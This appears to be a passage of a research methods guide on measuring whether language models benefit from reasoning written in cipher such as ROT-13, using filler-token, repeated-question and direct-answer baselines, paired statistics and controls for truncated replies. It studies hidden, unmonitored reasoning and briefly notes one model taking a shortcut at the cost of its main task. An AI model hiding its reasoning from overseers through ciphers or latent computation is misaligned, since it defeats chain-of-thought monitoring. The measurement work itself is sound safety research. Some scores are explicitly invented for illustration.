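
### When to accept a question set

An experimenter can check a candidate set in a small trial with direct answers and plain reasoning, before any ciphered run. The thresholds here are rules of thumb:

- Plain reasoning beats direct answers by at least 20 points on the model under test. With about 900 questions and scores near 50%, two independent runs can easily differ by up to five points through chance, which is already a quarter of a 20-point gap.
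- The direct score lies between about 20% and 60%, and clearly above guessing. If it is close to zero, the problems may be so far out of reach that filler could not help even a model that knows how to use it.
- The solve rate for direct answers falls as the problems get harder and does not level off at the hard end.
- The answers are short and hard to guess, and plain reasoning solves nearly all of the easiest problems, which suggests that the answer key is sound.
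- At least 99% of the direct replies contain nothing but the answer, and the model used no hidden reasoning tokens.
- The experimenter chose the questions by type or difficulty, not by keeping the ones that the model had failed. If a model gets every question right half the time at random, its failures from one run will score about 50% in the next, which would look like an uplift of 50 points.

The experimenter has to repeat the trial for every new model. Generated questions make this easier because their length can be adjusted. If a model can follow 10 look-ups without writing anything, the experimenter can increase the number to 20 or 40 until the direct score falls back into the useful range.

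## Measuring what filler tokens add

Asking the same questions with filler tokens before the answer measures how much a model gains from extra text alone. In the first careful tests, that gain was zero.

### The null results of 2023

Lanham and colleagues had their model reason through the eight multiple-choice tests in writing, then replaced the reasoning with dots. They increased the number of dots five tokens at a time, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought for the question. The dots did not improve accuracy on any of the tests. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, long rows of dots lowered it slightly, perhaps because the model's training data contained little text like that.

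The experiment was unlikely to show a gain, though, because even plain reasoning helped much on only one of these tests, AQuA.

A replication at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no benefit for GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 either. These models had to write the filler themselves and often made mistakes, such as skipping a number while counting to 20. GPT-4 was a puzzling exception, as filler raised its score on GSM8K by about ten points. A second prompt gave a similar result, but there was no clear gain on three other maths tasks.

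### What a count to 300 adds

The picture changed in December 2025 with *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. On the two sets of maths problems described above, Greenblatt followed each problem with a line that counted from 1 to some number, and then required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored as follows:

| Filler | Competition problems | Generated arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
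| None | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Count to 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Count to 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Count to 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Count to 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| Count to 3,000 | 50.2% | not tested |

Counting to 300 on the competition problems and counting to 100 on the arithmetic each produced a gain that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries if filler had no effect. Both gains are still small next to the gain from reasoning. On the competition problems, counting to 300 added 5.8 points, about 13% of the 45.4 points that plain reasoning added. A ciphered run on these problems would have to score clearly above 51% before anyone could attribute any gain to the content of the ciphered text.

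Counting was not essential. Rows of dots raised the competition score to 50%, and 300 words of placeholder Latin raised it to 51%.

The prompt said the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem", and a reader of the post suspected that this wording, not the filler, caused the gain. The model scored 50.4% when Greenblatt removed the remark, and 51.1%, the same as with the original wording, when the prompt called the numbers distractors. When the prompt said there would be filler but contained none, the model scored 45.8%, barely above its direct score, so the gain for this model came from the tokens.

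Filler made no significant difference on either set for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 or any of the three small Claude Haiku models, so GPT-4's earlier gain on GSM8K did not carry over to these problems. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 43.2% to 56.8% on the arithmetic problems. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 37.0% to 44.0% on the competition problems, a larger gain than its successor's.

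### Repeating the question

An experimenter can also fill the space with more copies of the question. Opus 4.5 gained about as much from this as from counting. It scored 51.2% on the competition problems with five copies and 59.8% on the arithmetic with ten.

Some other models gain much more from copies than from numbers. GPT-5.2 went from 25.0% to 33.3% on the arithmetic with ten copies, but only to 26.2% with a count to 100. The open model Qwen3-235B went from 31.6% to 35.8% on the competition problems with five copies, and to 32.7% with a count to 300, a change small enough to be due to chance.

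Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) argue in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that repeating a prompt helps because each token can attend only to earlier ones. One of their tasks lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. When the model first reads the names, it doesn't yet know which one it will need. The names in the second copy come after the first copy's question, so the model can look for the right one as it reads. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on this task from 21% to 97%. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. However, *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, reports a benefit for a GPT model but none for Claude Haiku.

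This matters for ciphers because, as Leviathan and colleagues note, reasoning models often learn in training to start by restating the question. A chain of thought that only restates the question in ROT-13 could raise accuracy without containing any reasoning, because it gives the model a second look at it. A comparison with dots would not rule this out, since dots contain no part of the question. Extra copies of the question are a stricter baseline than dots, and a copy in ROT-13 would be closer still to what a ciphered chain might contain.

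### Other tasks and other models

The competition problems mix many kinds of difficulty. Brauer and colleagues used simpler tasks with known intermediate steps. Their prompts contained five solved examples, each with filler in the same place. The table gives the direct score and the best filler score:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add a given one | 54% → 72% | not reported |
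| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and pick out one letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In one of the systems of equations, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the question asks for twice *cad* minus 29. The model has to calculate 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring several other variables. Kimi K2 worked on a slightly easier version.

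The four steps in that example are serial, but they are small and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so they may well fit into a single pass. The example can therefore still be consistent with the claim that filler adds width and not depth. The extra positions could help with other parts of the task, such as finding the right variable among the irrelevant ones. Greenblatt makes a similar point about the maths problems.

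When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the counting filler raised its accuracy by only about three points. But the filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned many right answers wrong. Equal scores with filler and with direct answering therefore don't show that the model ignored the filler.

Kimi K2.5, which its developer trained to reason at length, also gained when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning, going from 31% to 46% on the equations. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task but nothing on the additions.

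Another comparison of many models comes from Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models the same 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and 1,000 arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's, with ten solved examples in each prompt and a count to 100 as filler. The table lists eight of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
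|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

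Differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance, but the Opus 4.5 result on arithmetic is not, because it closely matches the 46.8% and 58.7% that Greenblatt found on a separately generated set of problems. GPT-5.5 already scored close to the maximum on both tasks, so filler tokens could add very little.

Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 a second task alongside multiplication. The system prompt told it to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications did not fall. On two harder rules, which depended on the remainder after division by 3 or 7, filler made no significant difference. Filler raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on the odd products from 0% to 98.8%, but the model got many more of the other multiplications wrong, so it had probably found a shortcut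 and neglected its main task.

### Why some tests still find no gain

Leviathan and colleagues also padded their prompts with dots to match the length of the doubled prompts. The padding did not improve performance on their tests. Their seven models included DeepSeek V3, which gained so much on the equations.

The length of the filler is an unlikely explanation, because every length Brauer and colleagues tried on the equations brought a significant gain. The wording seems a more likely one, because the prompts with filler told the model to ignore the dots as irrelevant. Calling the filler a distraction didn't hurt Opus 4.5's performance, but that doesn't rule out an effect on older models.

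The choice of models explains much of the difference. Three of the seven models also appear in Greenblatt's tests on competition problems, where filler lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.8 points and raised Claude Haiku 3's by 0.6 and DeepSeek V3's by 2.2. Filler helped these three models little on ordinary maths problems in either set of tests.

The task probably helps explain DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on the equations. They need a few small steps on small numbers, while Greenblatt's arithmetic has five to seven operations and often produces large numbers. DeepSeek V3 solved only 16.7% of the arithmetic directly and 18.0% with filler. Filler may help most with problems that a model can almost solve directly. The solved examples could also have contributed, because they showed the model how an answer follows the dots.

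However, a moderate direct score does not guarantee a gain. In the table above, Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% on arithmetic and gained almost nine points, while DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% and gained nothing.

Tests of factual knowledge show a different pattern. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested six kinds of filler, including spaces, dots and line breaks, on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using prompts without solved examples. On the harder ARC science questions, 64 spaces raised the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 53.0%, but no number of spaces tested raised the largest model's score by more than 0.2 points. On MMLU, spaces added at most about a quarter of a point to the largest model's score, and every number of spaces tested lowered the score of a model with four billion parameters.

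Jang and colleagues conclude that small models use the extra positions to make up for their limited capacity, but Greenblatt found a benefit only in fairly capable models. Both could be right if different mechanisms are involved, since a multiple-choice science question may require no intermediate steps. Either way, a gain on one kind of question is weak evidence of a gain on another.

### Place, length and authorship

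Filler has to come after the question to help. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler before the question on the tasks they used. Baherwani and colleagues found the same for Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" repeated as filler. Placing it after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic, while placing it before the question changed the scores by 1.6 and −1.6 points, which is within the range of chance. This fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because it has no access to the question at positions that come before it.

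The filler must also come before the word "Answer:". When Jang and colleagues put it afterwards, scores on the maths tests fell sharply. A model given a long row of spaces after "Answer:" is likely to produce another space.

An experimenter comparing filler with ciphered reasoning should match their lengths in tokens, not words. A count to 100 takes about 200 tokens, because the spaces between the numbers also use tokens. Baherwani and colleagues used the model's own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, to adjust the number of words in each kind of filler until it was the length they wanted. If the ciphered reasoning for a question takes 600 tokens, a count to roughly 300 matches it. Since a model usually writes more on hard questions, matching the length for each question is better than using the average.

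Comparing ciphered reasoning with filler of the same length can overstate the benefit of the reasoning. Filler improves a model's accuracy up to a point and then reduces it, and a long ciphered chain of thought may be well past that point. GPT-4.1 scored 15.8% on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems when it answered directly and 11.0% after counting to 1,000. Suppose ciphered reasoning of the same length scored 15%. It would beat the matched filler by four points but still do slightly worse than answering directly.

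Too many filler tokens can make a smaller model's accuracy collapse. The 32-billion-parameter model that Jang and colleagues tested still scored 82.0% on MMLU with 1,024 spaces, but it scored 45.9% with 2,048 and 17.2% with 8,192, which is worse than guessing.

A model reasoning in cipher writes its own text, so the closest comparison is filler that the model also writes itself, although in most filler experiments the experimenter supplies it. Opus 4.5 gained 10.2 points on multiplication when it wrote "pause" repeatedly and 8.9 when the experimenter supplied the words. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the 10.2-point gain shows that filler can help even when the model writes it.

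Brauer and colleagues got a similar result with Kimi K2.5 on the equations. It scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. But these figures cover only the 927 of 1,300 attempts in which the model followed the format. In 21% of attempts it skipped the dots and answered immediately, in 7% it wrote the wrong number of dots, and in 1% it reasoned in words. If it skipped the dots more often on hard problems, the remaining problems were easier than average. Supplying the filler instead of having the model write it avoids this possible bias, so it is worth testing both.

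### Which filler to use

The kind of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds and found that the choice can matter a lot in other settings. Their fillers included counting sequences, prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states, lorem ipsum and strings of random characters.

When Qwen3-235B did multiplication, the ranking of filler kinds depended on how many solved examples were in the prompt. The kinds that lowered the score most without examples generally did best with five or ten, and vice versa. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered the score without examples but raised it with ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered the score without examples, and the average change across all 17 was a drop of 1.8 points. With ten examples, all 17 raised it, by an average of 2.1 points.

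The ranking also changes with the model and the task. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5 but did not help Qwen3-235B when it had 100 filler tokens and ten examples. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code, but none helped it with arithmetic. Strings of random characters improved Opus 4.5's arithmetic but not its multiplication.

Any test of ciphers should include random strings, because they look the most like base64 of the 17 kinds of filler. If a model gains ten points from counting but nothing from random strings, ciphered text may not give it the usual benefit of filler either. In that case, if the model scored the same with ciphered reasoning as with counting, the net uplift of zero would understate how much the reasoning helped.

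### Filler scores that mislead

Gemini 3 Pro solved 53.2% of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems directly and 31.8% with a count to 100 as filler. If that count were the only baseline, ciphered reasoning that scored no better than answering directly would appear to add 21 points. Extra text can still help the model. Ten copies of the problem raised its arithmetic score to 68.3%, and a count to 300 raised its score on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%.

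The cause of the fall is unknown. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), which tests questions that combine several facts, offers a possible clue. It leaves Gemini models out of one comparison because they returned written reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler. If the same thing happened on the arithmetic problems, the low score might be due to replies in the wrong form rather than worse calculation.

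Some filler lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy by making it abandon the short answer format and write very long replies. When Baherwani and colleagues ran the model on their own computers with ten solved examples, it got 90.6% of the multiplications right without filler, but almost none after a list of animals, fruits or colours. Mixing animal names into a harmless number sequence had the same effect once the names made up a quarter of the filler. Accuracy also depended on the setup for running the model. Through an outside provider, it scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler.

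The result for Claude Opus 4.6 has the opposite error. Its arithmetic score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, by far the largest gain among the 13 models. But the developer's interface did not allow prefilling, and the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, so the 91.7% covers only the remaining 10% or so, which were probably mostly easier problems.

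They could measure the size of this error on Opus 4.5, which does allow prefilling. Without prefilling, the model wrote out its reasoning in 61% of replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. With a prefilled answer, it reasoned in 0.3% of replies and scored 57.0%. Discarding the replies that contained reasoning had therefore raised the score by about ten points, nearly as much as the real gain from filler. A baseline inflated this much would completely hide a ten-point gain from reasoning in cipher.

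### A gain without reading the question

Even a cleanly measured gain from filler tokens may not come from hidden work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B with multiplication problems, each given without solved examples and followed by a count. They blocked the numbers in the count from attending to anything before them, so those positions had no access to the two numbers the model had to multiply. The model could still read the question when it produced its answer.

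The block made almost no difference. The model scored 57.3% answering directly, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another set of runs, it scored 41.8% answering directly, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. The gain with blocked filler cannot have come from calculations about the question at the filler positions.

Filler may instead change how the model processes the rest of the prompt. It moves the answer further from the question and spreads attention over more positions. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes gains from long meaningless sequences to shifts in the internal values at the meaningful tokens, which help the model use the important information more effectively. Shi, Wan and colleagues then changed these values directly and improved performance without adding any tokens.

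The result for Qwen3-235B doesn't necessarily apply to the larger gains. DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5 gained nothing from filler placed before the question, which suggests that filler helps them only when its tokens can attend to the question. This evidence is indirect, because moving the filler also changes its distance from the answer. A later section covers stronger evidence for DeepSeek V3, from experiments that transplant internal states from one problem to another.

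For measuring net uplift, why filler helps matters less than whether ciphered text helps in the same way. If filler helps only by separating the question from the answer, a ciphered chain will probably do the same, and subtracting the filler score removes the effect. If the benefit depends on particular tokens, ciphered text may get more or less of it than the chosen filler does, and the subtraction will be off by the difference.

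### Tuning the baseline

No single filler works for every model and task, so an experimenter has to search for a good one before each comparison. A reasonable search would cover counts, dots, random strings and repeated questions at several lengths, including the length of the ciphered text. Testing four kinds of filler at four lengths on 200 questions requires 3,200 very short replies, which take little compute compared with a run in which the model reasons at length.

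The main test should use different questions from the search for the best filler, to avoid overstating that filler's score. Suppose 17 kinds of filler are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of one point. The one that scores highest will then look, on average, about 1.8 points better than it is. Using that score as the baseline would hide part of any real gain from ciphered reasoning.

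The search uses 200 questions, which is enough to identify a filler that breaks the answer format but too few to separate two fillers that differ by a couple of points. The two or three best settings should go on to the main test, along with the length-matched filler if it isn't among them. If ciphered reasoning beats the matched filler but not the best one, it may have won only because the matched filler was too long or of the wrong kind. If even the best filler scores below the direct answer, ciphered reasoning should be judged against the direct answer.

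Training also complicates the comparison, because a model trained to write ROT-13, as in Fang and Marks's experiment, has practised with ciphered text but not with filler. Equal practice may not correct this. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on prompts that contained filler. On multiplication, the model soon settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet, but the training produced no lasting advantage from filler. Training on examples also failed. The trained model should at least answer the same questions directly and with filler, so that all the scores come from one set of weights.

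## Fixing the scores before the run, with a worked example

Even with good baselines, some scoring rules can make a useless cipher look helpful or hide a real gain, so the experimenter should choose the rules before seeing any ciphered answers.

Let *D*, *F*, *C* and *P* stand for accuracy with direct answers, filler tokens, ciphered reasoning and plain reasoning, all on the same questions.

| Quantity | Formula | Question |
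|---|---|---|
| Uplift | *C* − *D* | Does ciphered reasoning beat answering at once? |
| Net uplift | *C* − *F* | Does it beat the same amount of meaningless text? |
| Recovered share | (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*P* − *D*) | How much of the usual benefit of reasoning survives the cipher? |

The recovered share makes models with different gaps easier to compare, but it includes any gain from the extra tokens alone, so it should appear next to the share recovered with filler tokens.

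### Three invented scores

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems. Those scores can serve as anchors, with the count to 300 as the filler. The three ciphered scores below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Accuracy | Uplift (points) | Net uplift (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.2% | – | – | – |
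| Filler tokens | 51.0% | 5.8 | – | 13% |
| Ciphered reasoning, low (invented) | 40% | −5.2 | −11.0 | −11% |
| Ciphered reasoning, middle (invented) | 51% | 5.8 | 0.0 | 13% |
| Ciphered reasoning, high (invented) | 62% | 16.8 | 11.0 | 37% |
| Plain reasoning | 90.6% | 45.4 | – | 100% |

A ciphered score of 51% beats direct answers by almost six points but adds nothing over filler.

A model that scores 62% with ciphered reasoning does 11 percentage points better than it does with filler. Ciphered reasoning recovers 37% of the benefit of plain reasoning, but filler recovers 13%, so only the remaining 24% of the benefit could come from what the ciphered text contains.

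### Comparing the answers question by question

Could 11 points be luck? Both conditions use the same 907 questions, so the experimenter can pair the two answers to each question. Suppose the pairs turn out like this:

| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right with cipher | 403 | 160 |
| Wrong with cipher | 60 | 284 |

Only 220 questions help show which condition is better, because on the other 687 both conditions succeed or both fail. If the two conditions were equally good, the 220 would split like coin tosses, about 110 each, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The cipher condition was the one that succeeded on 160 of them, which is 6.7 standard deviations above 110. *McNemar's test* gives the same number directly, by dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum: *z* = (160 − 60) ÷ √220 = 100 ÷ √220 ≈ 6.7. A gap that large would occur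 by chance less than once in ten billion tries.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the test in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to language models. They explain that the usual error bars mislead here by treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, although a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions. For two versions of a model that both score about 50% and differ on 10% of the questions, treating the scores as separate overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. In the invented example, the unpaired calculation gives a *z* of 4.8 instead of 6.7. Both values are convincing, but a gain of three or four points could easily be significant in the paired test and not in the unpaired one.

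In the published filler result, Opus 4.5 answered about 53 more questions correctly with filler than without it. The *p*-value, which comes from a similar paired test, implies that roughly 111 answers changed, so filler turned about 82 wrong answers right and about 29 right answers wrong.

When few answers change, the experimenter should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly instead of using the square-root formula. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that with five or fewer changed pairs, no result can reach the usual 5% significance level, even if every change goes the same way.

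### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on the size of the difference and on how many answers change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% level:

smallest detectable difference = 2.802 × √(share of questions that change ÷ number of questions)

The constant, 2.802, is the sum of 1.960 for the 5% significance level and 0.842 for 80% power. Detecting a 2-point difference with 15% of questions changing therefore requires 0.15 × (2.802 ÷ 0.02)², or about 2,900 questions.

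| Difference to detect | 15% of questions change | 25% of questions change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,900 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 470 | 790 |
| 10 points | 120 | 200 |

So the 907 competition problems are plenty to detect a net uplift of 11 points, but far too few to detect one of 2 points. If 15% of the problems switch between right and wrong from one condition to the other, the smallest difference that 907 problems can reliably detect is 3.6 points. The 3,000 generated arithmetic problems would be just enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

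The experimenter can't know in advance how many answers will change. Schepers and colleagues solve the same problem for a clinical trial of glaucoma surgery in children. Partway through the trial, the researchers count the pairs with different outcomes, without looking at which treatment did better, and use that count to set the final number of patients. Schepers and colleagues prove that this doesn't raise the false positive rate. An experimenter who can generate more questions could do the same after the first few hundred, as long as the count doesn't reveal whether the cipher or the filler is doing better.

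### One answer per question is a noisy measure

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers change between identical runs. If a model has a 50% chance of being right on each question in one fifth of the set, and its results on the rest don't change, about 10% of all the questions will be right in one run and wrong in the other.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example with 198 questions from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), using ten answers per question instead of one shrinks the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison needs a difference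 of 11 points to be significant, while one with pairing and averaging needs only 2 to 4.

Ten answers to the same question are not independent results, so the experimenter has to average the scores for each question first and then test the 907 differences. Since the averages are fractions, a paired *t*-test replaces McNemar's test.

Direct answers and filler runs take little compute to repeat, while each ciphered chain may take thousands of tokens. Repeating only the direct and filler conditions helps less than repeating all three, because the noise in the ciphered score remains. Miller advises against reducing noise by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely token. That setting changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn a 60% chance of success on a question into certain success, which makes scores depend more on the particular questions.

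### When two scores are equal

If ciphered reasoning and filler both score 51%, the ciphered reasoning may still help, because a small test could have missed the difference. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* about companies that call a compressed model equivalent to the original. None of the 16 claims Singh audited had specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

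The remedy is to choose a margin before the run, such as ±3 points, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With 907 questions, equal scores and 15% of answers changing, the interval runs from −2.1 to 2.1 points. That would support the claim that ciphered reasoning and filler score within 3 points of each other, but not within 2.

Two conditions can also get equal scores by answering different questions correctly. In Singh's collection of published results, 145 comparisons between a compressed model and its original had identical scores, but in 128 of them the two models had solved different sets of questions. If the model answered 70 questions correctly only with the cipher and another 70 only with filler, the ciphered text might be helping on one kind of problem and hurting on another. The experimenter should first compare two runs with the same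 filler, since random variation in the model's answers could produce that many changes by itself.

### Choosing among many fillers, prompts and ciphers

If an experimenter tries several cipher prompts or several fillers and keeps the best of each, both will look too good on the questions used to choose them. The two errors cancel only if the experimenter tries as many fillers as cipher prompts. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate that the best of 4 equally good candidates will look about 1.03 standard errors too good, and the best of 16 about 1.77. With a standard error of 1.5 points, choosing from 16 equally good cipher prompts and 4 equally good fillers would therefore overstate the cipher's net uplift over filler by about 1.1 points.

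Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference that kept selection and scoring separate. Part of that gap arose because the two methods choose prompts differently. But in 29 of 44 cases in one set of law tests, relying on that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether the winning prompt beat the default.

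Very small search sets inflate scores much more. Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best. When 16 questions were used to choose the version, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The main test therefore needs more than a few new questions.

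A related problem is that trying several ciphers makes a false positive more likely. An experimenter who tests five useless ciphers against filler, each at the 5% level, has up to a one-in-four chance that at least one appears to work. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison run, including any that an author might not want to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, would require the smallest of the five *p*-values to be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on. The claim that one cipher beats every filler tested needs no correction, because the cipher has to pass all of those tests.

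### Unfinished replies and unequal limits

Reasoning needs a token limit, and a reply that reaches it may contain no answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how much this can distort a comparison. With a limit of 512 tokens, the open model Qwen3-8B solved 93.1% of GSM8K with its reasoning mode off and only 56.9% with it on. Only 37.4% of the reasoning replies had finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The 99.0% overstates the accuracy of reasoning mode, since easy questions need less reasoning and finish first, but the 56.9% is low mostly because of the limit.

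Ciphered reasoning takes more tokens to write, so it will reach the same token limit sooner. If a chain of 6,000 tokens grows to 15,000 in ROT-13, a shared limit of 12,000 cuts off only the ciphered version. The recovered share would then be too low even if the model reasoned well in cipher. It is better to set each limit high enough for nearly every reply to finish, and to report the average lengths. Matching the filler to the ciphered text is a separate step.

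The experimenter should report unfinished answers separately for each condition, because an overall figure can hide differences between conditions. In a trial run described in *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), 50% to 53% of answers were cut off when the prompt contained extra context, compared with 38.6% when it did not, which made the comparison useless. Raising the length limit reduced the share of answers cut off from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, but did not fully solve the problem.

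If some replies remain unfinished, the experimenter can calculate the score twice, counting them all as wrong and then all as right. For example, if ciphered reasoning scores 51% with 12% of replies unfinished and counted as wrong, the score without the cutoffs could be from 51% to 63%, and the net uplift from 0 to 12 points. *CleanScore* (2026) used this method in a check for memorised test questions, but the range for one model was −24.5 to +25.8 points, too wide to support a conclusion. The paper therefore reported a rerun with a higher limit alongside the original result. It counted the rerun as adequate if at most 1% of replies were cut off, which is a sensible target for a ciphered run too.

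### Replies that leave the cipher

A finished reply may contain reasoning in plain English. Say this happens on 91 of the 907 questions in the run that scored 62%, and the model gets 82 of them right. There are at least three ways to score them:

| Treatment of replies in English | Ciphered score | Net uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Count the answer as given | 62% | 11 points |
| Count the reply as wrong | 53% | 2 points |
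| Use the filler result for the same question | 58% | 7 points |

Counting the answers as given credits the cipher with work done in English. Counting them as wrong treats refusing to use the cipher the same as being unable to reason in it. The last row assumes that filler gets 46 of the 91 right and treats cipher and filler as equal on these questions, which seems the fairest choice for net uplift. Dropping the replies would bring back the bias towards easy questions described earlier. The experimenter should pick one main rule and also report the results under the others.

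The rule for extracting answers also needs to be fixed before the run. In a small test by Singh, changing only this rule raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. A model that has been writing ROT-13 may give its answer as *avar* instead of *nine*. If the prompt asks for the answer in English, a strict program will mark this wrong even though the reasoning succeeded.

### What each pattern of scores supports

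The table applies only if plain reasoning clearly beats direct answers, nearly all replies finish and stay in cipher, and the test has enough questions.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher below direct answers | On these questions, the model does better without ciphered reasoning | Whether the text carries useful results whose benefit the cost of encoding cancels |
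| Cipher above direct answers but below filler | Meaningless text is a better use of the space | Whether the content helps a little but the cipher disrupts hidden computation |
| Cipher above direct answers and level with filler | The model gains from having text before the answer | Whether the content adds nothing or adds as much as the cipher costs |
| Cipher above counts and dots but level with repeated questions | The gain may come from a second look at the question | Whether the ciphered text contains reasoning or mostly restates the question |
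| Cipher above every filler but well below plain reasoning | Ciphered reasoning gives the model something that the tested fillers do not | Whether the gain comes from the written steps or from the instruction to reason |
| Cipher close to plain reasoning | The cipher costs the model little on these questions | Whether the answer depends on the ciphered steps |

A low score is the easiest to overinterpret. With the invented score of 40%, the model does five points worse than when it answers directly. The ciphered steps might still add ten points if the work of encoding lowers accuracy by fifteen. To estimate the effect of encoding, the experimenter can have the model encode an unrelated passage of the same length in ROT-13 before it answers. If accuracy then falls to 30%, ciphered reasoning scores ten points higher than encoding unrelated text, even though its uplift is negative. The estimate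 is rough because an unrelated passage may also distract the model from the question.

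## Running the ciphered condition, and what such runs have found

Getting a model to write its reasoning in cipher is harder than it sounds, and a model that does so may still have solved the problem in plain English elsewhere.

### Getting the model to write in cipher

Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate stretch of text before the reply, and they often ignore instructions about it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 such models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. The frontier models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models had understood the instructions, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking them and then continued to do so.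 They complied less often when they reasoned for longer.

Writing in ROT-13 is much more demanding than writing in lowercase, and an experimenter who doesn't check the reasoning may well end up scoring runs in which the model reasoned in plain English. Compliance also varies with a model's size and training, so the experimenter has to measure it for each model. Among the open models that OpenAI tested, larger ones complied somewhat more often, while reinforcement learning on maths cut one model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

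The simplest way around the problem is to switch the reasoning mode off and have the model write its ciphered steps in the visible reply. As in the direct run, the experimenter then has to confirm that the model used no hidden reasoning tokens. With hidden reasoning on, the model could solve the apple problem in English and then translate its solution into ROT-13, so the score would measure plain reasoning instead of ciphered reasoning.

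Some models can't write the cipher. The open models that Fang and Marks prompted failed even when asked only for the capital of Hawaii, although Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded. A short test before the main run that only asks models to encode text would identify the ones that can't.

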